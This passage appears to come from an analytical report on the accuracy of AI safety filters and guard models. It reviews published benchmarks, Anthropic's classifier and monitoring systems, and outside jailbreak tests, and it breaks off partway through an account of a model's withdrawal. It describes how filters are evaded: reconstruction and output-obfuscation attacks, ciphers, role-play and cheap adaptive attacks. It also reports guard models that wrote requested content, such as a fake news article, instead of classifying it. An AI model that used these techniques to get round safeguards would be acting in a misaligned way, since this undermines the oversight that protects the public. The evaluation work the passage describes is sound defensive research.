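Guard models are newer, and many classify text against a list of specific harms instead of general toxicity. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections: 100 plainly harmful requests, 700 jailbreak prompts, and 500 ordinary messages to a chatbot. The other 145 were new, and Young classed 135 of them as attacks and 10 as harmless. More than half of the new prompts place a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security check.

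| Guard model | Harmless prompts misjudged | Harmful prompts misjudged | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8.8% | 18.0% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 8.2% | 22.0% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 12.0% | 22.9% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 5.7% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 10.2% | 55.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
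| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 35.9% | 42.4% | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 34.3% | 50.1% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 4.1% | 67.8% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 2.7% | 78.2% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community version) | 0.6% | 95.5% | not given | not given |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. All nine models for which Young gives both figures did worse on the new prompts.

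The error columns seem to count replies with no readable verdict as well as false positives and false negatives. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has an error rate of 50.1% on the harmful prompts, but Young reports elsewhere that it let only 12.5% of them through. Unreadable replies presumably make up the difference.

Some guard models answered prompts instead of classifying them. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. When someone claiming to be a journalism student asked for a sample of fake news, the Granite model wrote the article. Young calls this the "helpful mode" jailbreak and suggests that the models fell back on their earlier training as assistants. Both percentages count long, conversational replies identified by software, and not all of these were harmful. In one of Young's examples, the Nemotron model played a customer service agent. A guard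 model's output normally goes to another program rather than to the user, so the practical danger depends on whether that program lets an exchange through when it finds no verdict.

Young also found that the smaller model was more accurate in two families, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9% and LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 48.4%, but the smaller model flags far more prompts, which helped it because two thirds of the test prompts were harmful. It flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger model. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the two would have scored about 61% and 60%. The smaller ShieldGemma model's advantage is more robust, though its accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on how Young worded the instructions.

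### Why accuracy fell on the new prompts

Young mainly suggests contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the public prompts or something close to them. Young concedes that the study cannot prove this, and the new set differs from the public one in several other ways.

Harmless prompts make up 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one, and most of the models are much better at classifying harmless prompts than harmful ones. A model's accuracy would therefore fall on the new set even if it caught harmful prompts equally well in both. Young's figures allow a rough correction, assuming each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. By this estimate, LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, so almost all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the change in mix. Qwen3Guard-8B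 caught about 91% and 30%, so the change in mix does not explain its drop. The drop is also far too large to be sampling error, which Young puts at about 8 points either way for the new set.

The new prompts are also harder to classify, and some of the labels are open to dispute. In one of Young's examples, a customer asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a filter that blocked it would be withholding safety advice. The models let through more than 80% of the prompts in each of these two categories, and Young counted those as misses. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but the developer of a guard model might draw the line elsewhere. Young also acknowledges that the new prompts may favour styles of attack expected to succeed.

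Across all the models, the error rate on the public jailbreak prompts was about 55%, even though many had circulated since 2022 or 2023, so publication alone does not seem to make a prompt easy to classify. The error rate on the plainly harmful public requests was 9% to 28%, depending on the category. How openly a prompt asks for something harmful may matter as much as whether the model has seen it before. A cleaner test of contamination would reword the public requests, keep them equally blunt, and measure whether accuracy still fell.

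Young's results are therefore good evidence that a high score on public prompts does not carry over to disguised or borderline requests, but weak evidence about why. They do not support Young's advice to judge guard models mainly by how small the drop is, because a model that guessed at random would show no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, but it scored only 56.2% on public prompts and 49.7% on the disguised or borderline ones.

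### Larger and more recent comparisons

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 texts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, an ICLR workshop paper. They rank the models by recall because they consider missing harmful content worse than blocking harmless content. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard came first, catching 84% of the harmful texts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which is five times the size, caught 25%.

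Ranking by recall alone favours filters that flag a lot. Harsh and colleagues do not list false positive rates, but their other figures imply rates of about 46% for Qwen Guard and 7% for GPT-OSS Safeguard. Qwen Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and most of its lead in recall comes from Harsh and colleagues' decision to count "controversial" as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, the model would have caught 47% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. That false positive rate matches GPT-OSS Safeguard's, which makes the comparison fairer, and Qwen Guard's recall is still nearly twice as high.

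The labels are a bigger problem. About 85% of the texts, including every harmless one, come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Harsh and colleagues labelled these harmful if their highest Perspective score exceeded 0.5. Raising that cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 would reduce the share of the whole benchmark labelled harmful from 91% to 24%, and Qwen Guard's precision from 97% to 34%, although its verdicts stay the same. The scores behind each label are also averaged over a prompt and its continuation, but Harsh and colleagues write that they evaluated only prompts, so the labels may depend partly on text that the guard models never saw.

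The benchmark therefore measures agreement with Perspective for most of its texts. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged only 22% of the texts that Perspective marked as toxic, but 63% of those that human labellers had marked as harmful and more than 92% in two sets of plainly harmful requests. Harsh and colleagues infer that the model relies on keywords, but an equally good explanation is that its developers never meant it to block rude language.

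Labels agreed on by people can also be unreliable, a problem Hu examined in *Safety-Flag* (July 2026). Hu took about 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless, and had two recent LLMs relabel a sample of 150 without seeing the original labels. The LLMs agreed closely with the original labels overall, but noticeably less on one benchmark, Aegis, although they still agreed with each other there. This suggests that some of the original Aegis labels are wrong or do not match the written policy, but the evidence is weak because the sample included only 25 Aegis items.

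Hu compared four guard models with six general-purpose LLMs instructed to act as filters. On average, the general-purpose models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless items and missed 18% of harmful ones, but their results varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. All four guard models flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose average, but two of them missed far more harmful ones.

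Several guard models appear in more than one of these studies. The table lists each model's false positive and false negative rates by study. Young's figures again include unreadable replies.

| Guard model | Young | Harsh and colleagues | Hu |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 8% / 22% | 33% / 26% | 13% / 11% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 10% / 55% | 31% / 23% | not tested |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 12% / 23% | 25% / 31% | not tested |
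| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% / 68% | not tested | 4% / 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3% / 78% | not tested | 5% / 35% |

WildGuard's false positive rate varies fourfold across the columns, although the model is the same. Young's harmless prompts are mostly ordinary messages, whereas those of Harsh and colleagues are texts that Perspective scored below the cutoff, some only slightly below it. WildGuard also did well in Hu's study partly because one of the benchmarks comes from the same project as its training data. Llama Guard 3's miss rate was more than twice as high in Young's test as in Hu's. Three quarters of Young's harmful prompts are jailbreak scripts, many of which ask the model to play a role, and a filter that screens for dangerous topics may find none in them.

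The company Artificial Analysis compared a wider range of guard models on 7,232 prompts from three public sets, in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guard models were included. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* states that the firm carried out the analysis independently, and it discloses the instructions given to each model, so others can repeat the work. Some of the firm's choices still affect the ranking. It wrote its own policies for models that need one, and its policy for ShieldGemma covers more than the four kinds of harm Google designed the model to detect.

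The firm's headline figure is the average F1 score, which combines precision P and recall r as

F1 = 2·P·r / (P + r).

F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set, because precision does. A filter that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.92 on a set that is half harmful, but 0.70 on one that is 7% harmful, like Artificial Analysis's largest set. The firm's average counts its three sets equally, even though one has 450 prompts and another has 5,083. The firm also charts recall and the share of harmless prompts allowed, which are more useful to someone choosing a filter.

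Average scores across all kinds of harm hide weak spots. *PolyGuard*, a 2025 benchmark built from the safety rules of eight fields such as finance and law, tested 19 guard models and found that many had scores that varied widely across risk categories.

### What fixed test sets leave out

Harmful items made up 55% of the texts in the study by Harsh and colleagues and 65% of Young's, far more than a typical service receives. Hu gives a formula for choosing a filter when harm is rarer. If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate, m the false negative rate, and a miss is c times as costly as a false alarm, the expected cost per item is

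(1 − b)·f + b·c·m.

With Hu's error rates, if a miss is as bad as a false alarm (c = 1), Llama Guard 3 is a better choice than WildGuard until about 26% of traffic is harmful, even though it misses three times as much harmful content. If a miss is ten times as bad, WildGuard becomes the better choice once about 3% of traffic is harmful. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, WildGuard is better only when a miss is at least about 3,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Missing instructions for a weapon that could kill many people may be that bad, but missing an insult almost certainly isn't.

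On the service described earlier, where 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, Qwen3Guard-8B with the error rates Young measured would catch 82 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag about 88,000 harmless ones. A developer could raise the threshold or send flagged exchanges to a second filter, but the benchmark does not measure how many harmful exchanges would then get through.

Small test sets also cannot measure the low false positive rates that live services need. A filter that flagged none of Young's 510 harmless prompts could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.6%, well above the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's system refused. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak defences by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), found that evaluators frequently overlook how often a filter blocks harmless prompts.

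The studies by Young, by Harsh and colleagues and by Artificial Analysis test guard models only on users' prompts, so their results may not hold when the same models check responses. A harmful prompt that passes the filter may still fail as an attack, because the LLM behind the filter may refuse to answer. Wang and colleagues therefore report both the share of attacks that pass the filter and the share that also produce harmful output.

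Young, Hu, and Harsh et al. tested only in English. Young cites earlier work in which guard models did consistently worse in other languages, so the English figures probably overstate how well the models would work for a service with users around the world. Young also tested single messages, which leaves out attacks that build up over a conversation.

Fixed test sets also leave out adaptive attacks. Anyone can download most of these guard models and test attacks unobserved on a private copy before targeting a service that uses one. The false negative rates in these benchmarks therefore probably understate how often a determined attacker could get past the same filter.

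## What developers report about filters in live use

Developers can see how a filter handles the requests people send in live use, including ones that researchers did not think to put in a fixed test set. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published figures from both test sets and live use for the filters on its Claude models. The company chose what to measure and release, and some of the best-known figures are easy to misread.

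### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, from February 2025, describes how Anthropic built filters from a "constitution", a written list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude helped to write many requests and responses for each kind of content, which Anthropic then varied by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained an input filter and an output filter on these examples, and added harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false positives. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can amend the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

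Anthropic first tested a prototype against human attackers (red-teamers). It offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single jailbreak to get a guarded Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and nobody won. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and any filter can resist attacks if it refuses enough requests.

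Anthropic then built a more permissive version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including some designed to get past filters. The filters reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's users, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this rise was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to tell whether the filters caused extra refusals. The result fits a rise of 0.76 points about as well as it fits no rise.

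The prize contest therefore tested a different version from the one with the low refusal rate. The evidence that the low-refusal version resists attacks came from a fixed list of attacks that Anthropic had generated itself.

A public demonstration in the same month was a harder test, because people could adapt their attacks to the filters. Anthropic posed eight questions about chemical weapons and left the filters unchanged for a week. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline case. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing sensitive words with harmless ones.

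Anthropic argues that the demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in real life. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone building a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. In a live service, Anthropic could also have investigated users who kept setting off the filters. Both points are reasonable, although a real attacker would have more time than the week participants had.

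### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues, who described the second version in January 2026, began work on it by looking for weaknesses in the first, and found two classes of attack that worked. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and has the model put them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that the answer makes no sense without the request.

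An exchange classifier helps against both disguised answers and scattered requests. Its input includes the instructions that led the model to disguise its answer. A scattered request often becomes easier to detect once the model starts to respond, because the model tends to reassemble the pieces in odd formats that resemble the ciphers in the classifier's training examples.

Disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions under normal conditions, but only 49% under one attack of this type and 32.3% under another. An attacker who evades the filter may therefore receive instructions that don't work. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this, because the loss varied so much between the two attacks that a cleverer one might avoid most of it.

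In a new round of red-teaming, attackers made serious breaks in the exchange classifier about half as often per attempt as in the older pair of filters. This is weak evidence that the exchange classifier is stronger, because it rests on 13 serious breaks of the older pair and two of the exchange classifier. If the two systems had been equally strong, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output filter it replaced, so some of any improvement may come from its size rather than from seeing the request.

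### A cheap first stage and a probe

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older filters. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a filter about a third of the size in front of it, which passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together with a more efficient second stage, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small filter still processed all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost.

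They then replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses numbers the LLM has already computed. In one worked example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

Training a probe to judge unfinished text is awkward, because each training label covers a whole exchange. Two responses may open with the same harmless words, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t in the text its own weight in training,

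w(t) = exp( z(t)/τ ) / Σ exp( z(s)/τ ),

where z(t) is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a large penalty, which is appropriate for a filter that ends the response at the first flag.

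Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The probe let through about 1.4% of successful attacks, nearly matching a filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, apparently because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

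In the final system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the Haiku filter, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(filter).

On this scale, 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm. Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 (88%) and the filter a score of −1 (27%). The combined score is 0.65, or 66%, so a high probe score can outweigh a mildly negative filter score. The filter can't outweigh a probe score below the threshold, because it doesn't run on those exchanges. An attack that the probe misses therefore succeeds, even if the filter would have easily detected it.

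### What counted as a break

Cunningham and colleagues gave their red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, an LLM listed the details that a harmful answer would contain, and further LLM calls checked how many of them a response included. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and as a universal jailbreak if it drew such answers to all eight.

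Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. Cunningham and colleagues retrained the first-generation design for the comparison, and computing use is given relative to that design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals on live traffic | Computing cost |
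|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and filter (final system) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost saving is clearly large. The ranking by strength is much less certain, because one break in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1 and 28 per million, a range that includes the rate for the oldest design. The range is also calculated as if attempts were independent, but people refine an attack over many tries. The tests differed too, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and prizes before testing the cascade.

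Nobody in the prize programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote. The difference suggests that finding one depends heavily on who is attacking and what tools they have.

The results also depend on how success was defined. An attack that obtained full answers to five of the eight questions would not have counted as high-risk, nor would one that obtained a third of the usual detail on all eight. This definition makes sense if the main worry is someone who needs help throughout a weapons project, but less sense if the worry is someone stuck on a single step.

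### What a refusal rate leaves out

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate in December 2025 by running the final system as a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning that the system scored real requests but did not act on them. A live filter might have a somewhat different rate, because people often reword a refused request and try again.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the 0.38% was the rise in Claude's total refusals in a small sample. The table has a better comparison from the same study, in which the older design refused 0.073% of live traffic. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore present before the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe was added. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

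None of these rates measures how much harm gets through. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

flag rate = r·b + f·(1 − b).

A filter's flag rate doesn't show how many harmful exchanges it catches. On a service with 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, a flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags. The filter may have caught all 100 harmful exchanges and wrongly flagged 400 harmless ones, or caught none and wrongly flagged 500. Staff could review the flags to find out how many were right, but they still wouldn't know how many harmful exchanges the filter had missed, because in live use nobody knows how many exchanges are harmful.

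A low refusal rate is therefore good evidence that a filter rarely bothers its users, but it hardly helps establish whether the filter stops attacks. Only the red-teaming tests that, and it used people Anthropic recruited rather than the attackers in Anthropic's traffic.

### A nuclear filter meets the news

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. After testing Claude for a year, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that the company had begun running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic.

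Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of harmful synthetic prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test used just over 300 prompts, so only about 80 could have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations could still flag none in a sample of 80. The test therefore falls well short of supporting Anthropic's suggestion that the filter would not flag legitimate discussions.

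The classifier soon produced false positives on real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. The synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, but these conversations were harder to classify. A second system, which reviews many flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of current events.

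The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending harmful prompts without knowing it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's account includes no error rate for real traffic, and professional testers using deliberately alarming prompts are probably easier to catch than people trying to avoid notice.

### Biology questions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology, because it considered the model capable of giving significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Blocked requests go to a fallback model, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This makes a false positive less disruptive than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer.

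Around Fable 5's launch, even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. This was partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are very probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It argued that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

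In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to exempt more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 then fell by about 85% in the company's own testing. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should notice the difference. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because they could be used for either medicine or weapons.

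The 85% reduction covers all fallbacks, including correct ones, so it doesn't measure the drop in false positives. Suppose the old filter triggered 1,000 fallbacks, 100 of them correct, and the new one triggers 150 on the same requests. If the new filter still catches all 100, false positives have dropped from 900 to 50. If it catches only 40, they have dropped from 900 to 110, and 60 requests that should have been blocked now get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and ambiguous requests, but gives no rate. The announcement is good evidence that Fable 5 became more useful, but it doesn't show whether the filter became more accurate or partly just more lenient.

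### A model that reviews its own conversations

A system that only alerts staff can tolerate more false positives than a filter that blocks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert system that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computing because the system reuses the saved results of Claude's earlier computations on the conversation. The added computing cost is under 2%, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

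At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes.

An invented example shows how far agreement and accuracy can differ. Suppose that 1,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 flagged conversations, so agreement is 78%. Its recall could be as low as 58% if those 780 include all 200 harmless conversations and it catches none of the harmful ones that the stronger classifier missed. Its recall could be as high as 98% if all 780 are harmful and it also catches the 200 that the stronger classifier missed.

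The upper end of that range is unlikely if both systems have the same blind spots. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic trained Claude for this task on assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Claude will tend to miss what that model fails to recognise. Some evidence suggests that Claude does more than copy, however. When Anthropic removed all examples of fraud or of cyberattacks from the training data, Claude still caught most such conversations, including 80% to 90% or more of the fraud. But that test, too, could only measure how well Claude caught harm that a person or another system had already labelled.

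A 1% false positive rate is also too high for blocking. On the service with 100 harmful exchanges in a million, self-assessment would wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic instead groups flags by customer every night, and its staff look at accounts that collect several urgent ones in a day. 凤凰网 adds that self-assessment would also do poorly as a live filter because each block, unlike a hidden flag, shows attackers which wording to change. For this reason, it reduced attackers' success in a test only from 79% to 54%.

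The strongest evidence for self-assessment is that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, as Zhang and colleagues report. In one case described by 凤凰网, a single business customer was responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. These findings also confirm that earlier safeguards had missed harm on a large scale, at least in areas outside the weapons filters, which refusal rates would not have revealed.

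### Traffic that no filter checked

A filter's error rate applies only to traffic that passes through the filter. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its biological weapons filters had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers find problems later.

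Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have served a harmful or a harmless purpose.

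The review is only partly reassuring. Staff relied on one model to choose what they would read, and that model misses some cases. Anthropic also concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the outside firms that supplied the contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's conversations would most likely be among the red-teaming ones, which staff only sampled. Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February 2026 as low, up from very low in its report at the time.

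Gaps of this kind can easily matter more than a filter's accuracy. If a share u of harmful requests arrives by routes without a filter, and the filter misses a share m of the rest, the share missed overall is

u + (1 − u)·m.

If a filter misses 5% of the harmful requests it checks, and a tenth of all harmful requests arrive by an unfiltered route, the overall miss rate is 14.5%. Improving the filter could not bring that rate below 10%. The contractors' share of harmful requests was probably far smaller than a tenth, but red-teaming would not have revealed the unfiltered route, because red-teamers attack filters where they are running.

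Anthropic concluded that similar problems it did not know about had become more likely. It had already learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had obtained an access key through a security flaw. For about two weeks, this route gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking filters for biology.

### Other developers

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then judges the conversations that are. They give no error rates. First-stage rates would not be comparable with Anthropic's, because a topic filter is meant to flag all biology conversations, including students' harmless questions, while Anthropic's probe is meant to detect attempts to obtain harmful answers.

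Hartmann and colleagues and Young report error rates for filters from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but these rates come from outside tests on fixed collections and are little guide to refusals or misses in live use. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosure of coverage failures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, pointed out that Anthropic had revealed much that it did not have to. Its disclosure does not show that its filters are worse than those of companies that have disclosed less.

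## Outside attacks on deployed filters, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Independent researchers, government testers and other companies also attack deployed filters, using methods that include some the developer didn't test. In June 2026, a report of one successful attack led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the attack mattered.

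### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

A test with a fixed list of attacks measures an average. If the list has N kinds of attack, tried equally often, and kind i succeeds with probability p(i), the expected success rate is

( p(1) + p(2) + … + p(N) ) / N.

An adaptive attacker looks for the largest of these probabilities. Suppose that 99 kinds of attack each succeed once in 1,000 tries and one kind succeeds 40% of the time. The success rate on the fixed test will be about 0.5%. An attacker who tries every kind five times, 500 tries in all, has a 92% chance of seeing the strongest one work at least once. The attacker can then use only that kind and succeed in 40% of tries against the same filter.

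Real attackers have two further advantages over a fixed, published list of prompts. They can try new attacks, which filters are less prepared for because developers train them on known ones. They can also learn from each response, keeping the changes that help and dropping the rest. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from several AI laboratories reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, although the papers introducing those defences had mostly reported success rates near zero.

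Fixed tests are still useful for comparing models. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, collects attacks in public competitions and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. In its November 2026 results, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. However, the index uses common attacks, so a good score is only weak evidence that a model would resist new ones.

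### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Testers usually find some way past a filter, so how much effort they needed is more informative than whether they succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute still found some way past every system it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* specifies that the comparison is between two models released six months apart, and that the improvement applies only to certain kinds of harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, a speaker from the institute attributed the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards such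 as separate classifiers, not to the models' greater capability.

The time needed to find a universal jailbreak has not clearly risen since. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in April 2026 the institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. One reason may be that the attackers improved too, since the institute had developed a stronger automated attack in February. The time depends on both the filter and the attacker, so it can fall even if the filter has become stronger.

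FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated the dollar cost of finding jailbreaks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It built a toolkit that automatically recombines known kinds of attack, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyberattacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain cost about $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would probably cost more than $14,000.

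The gap between the models is too large to be explained by the method. The $14,000 figure is harder to interpret because it is based on a low-effort attacker using this toolkit, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out. For some models, an expert who adapted the attacks found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even if the figure is accurate, it is less than the top prize in Anthropic's first red-teaming contest, and many criminal groups could afford it.

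### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to the partners in its Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive security work. Anthropic therefore relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the public from using abilities it considered too dangerous to release.

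Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed those safeguards, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS writes that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 12 June the Commerce Department responded with an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The US government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

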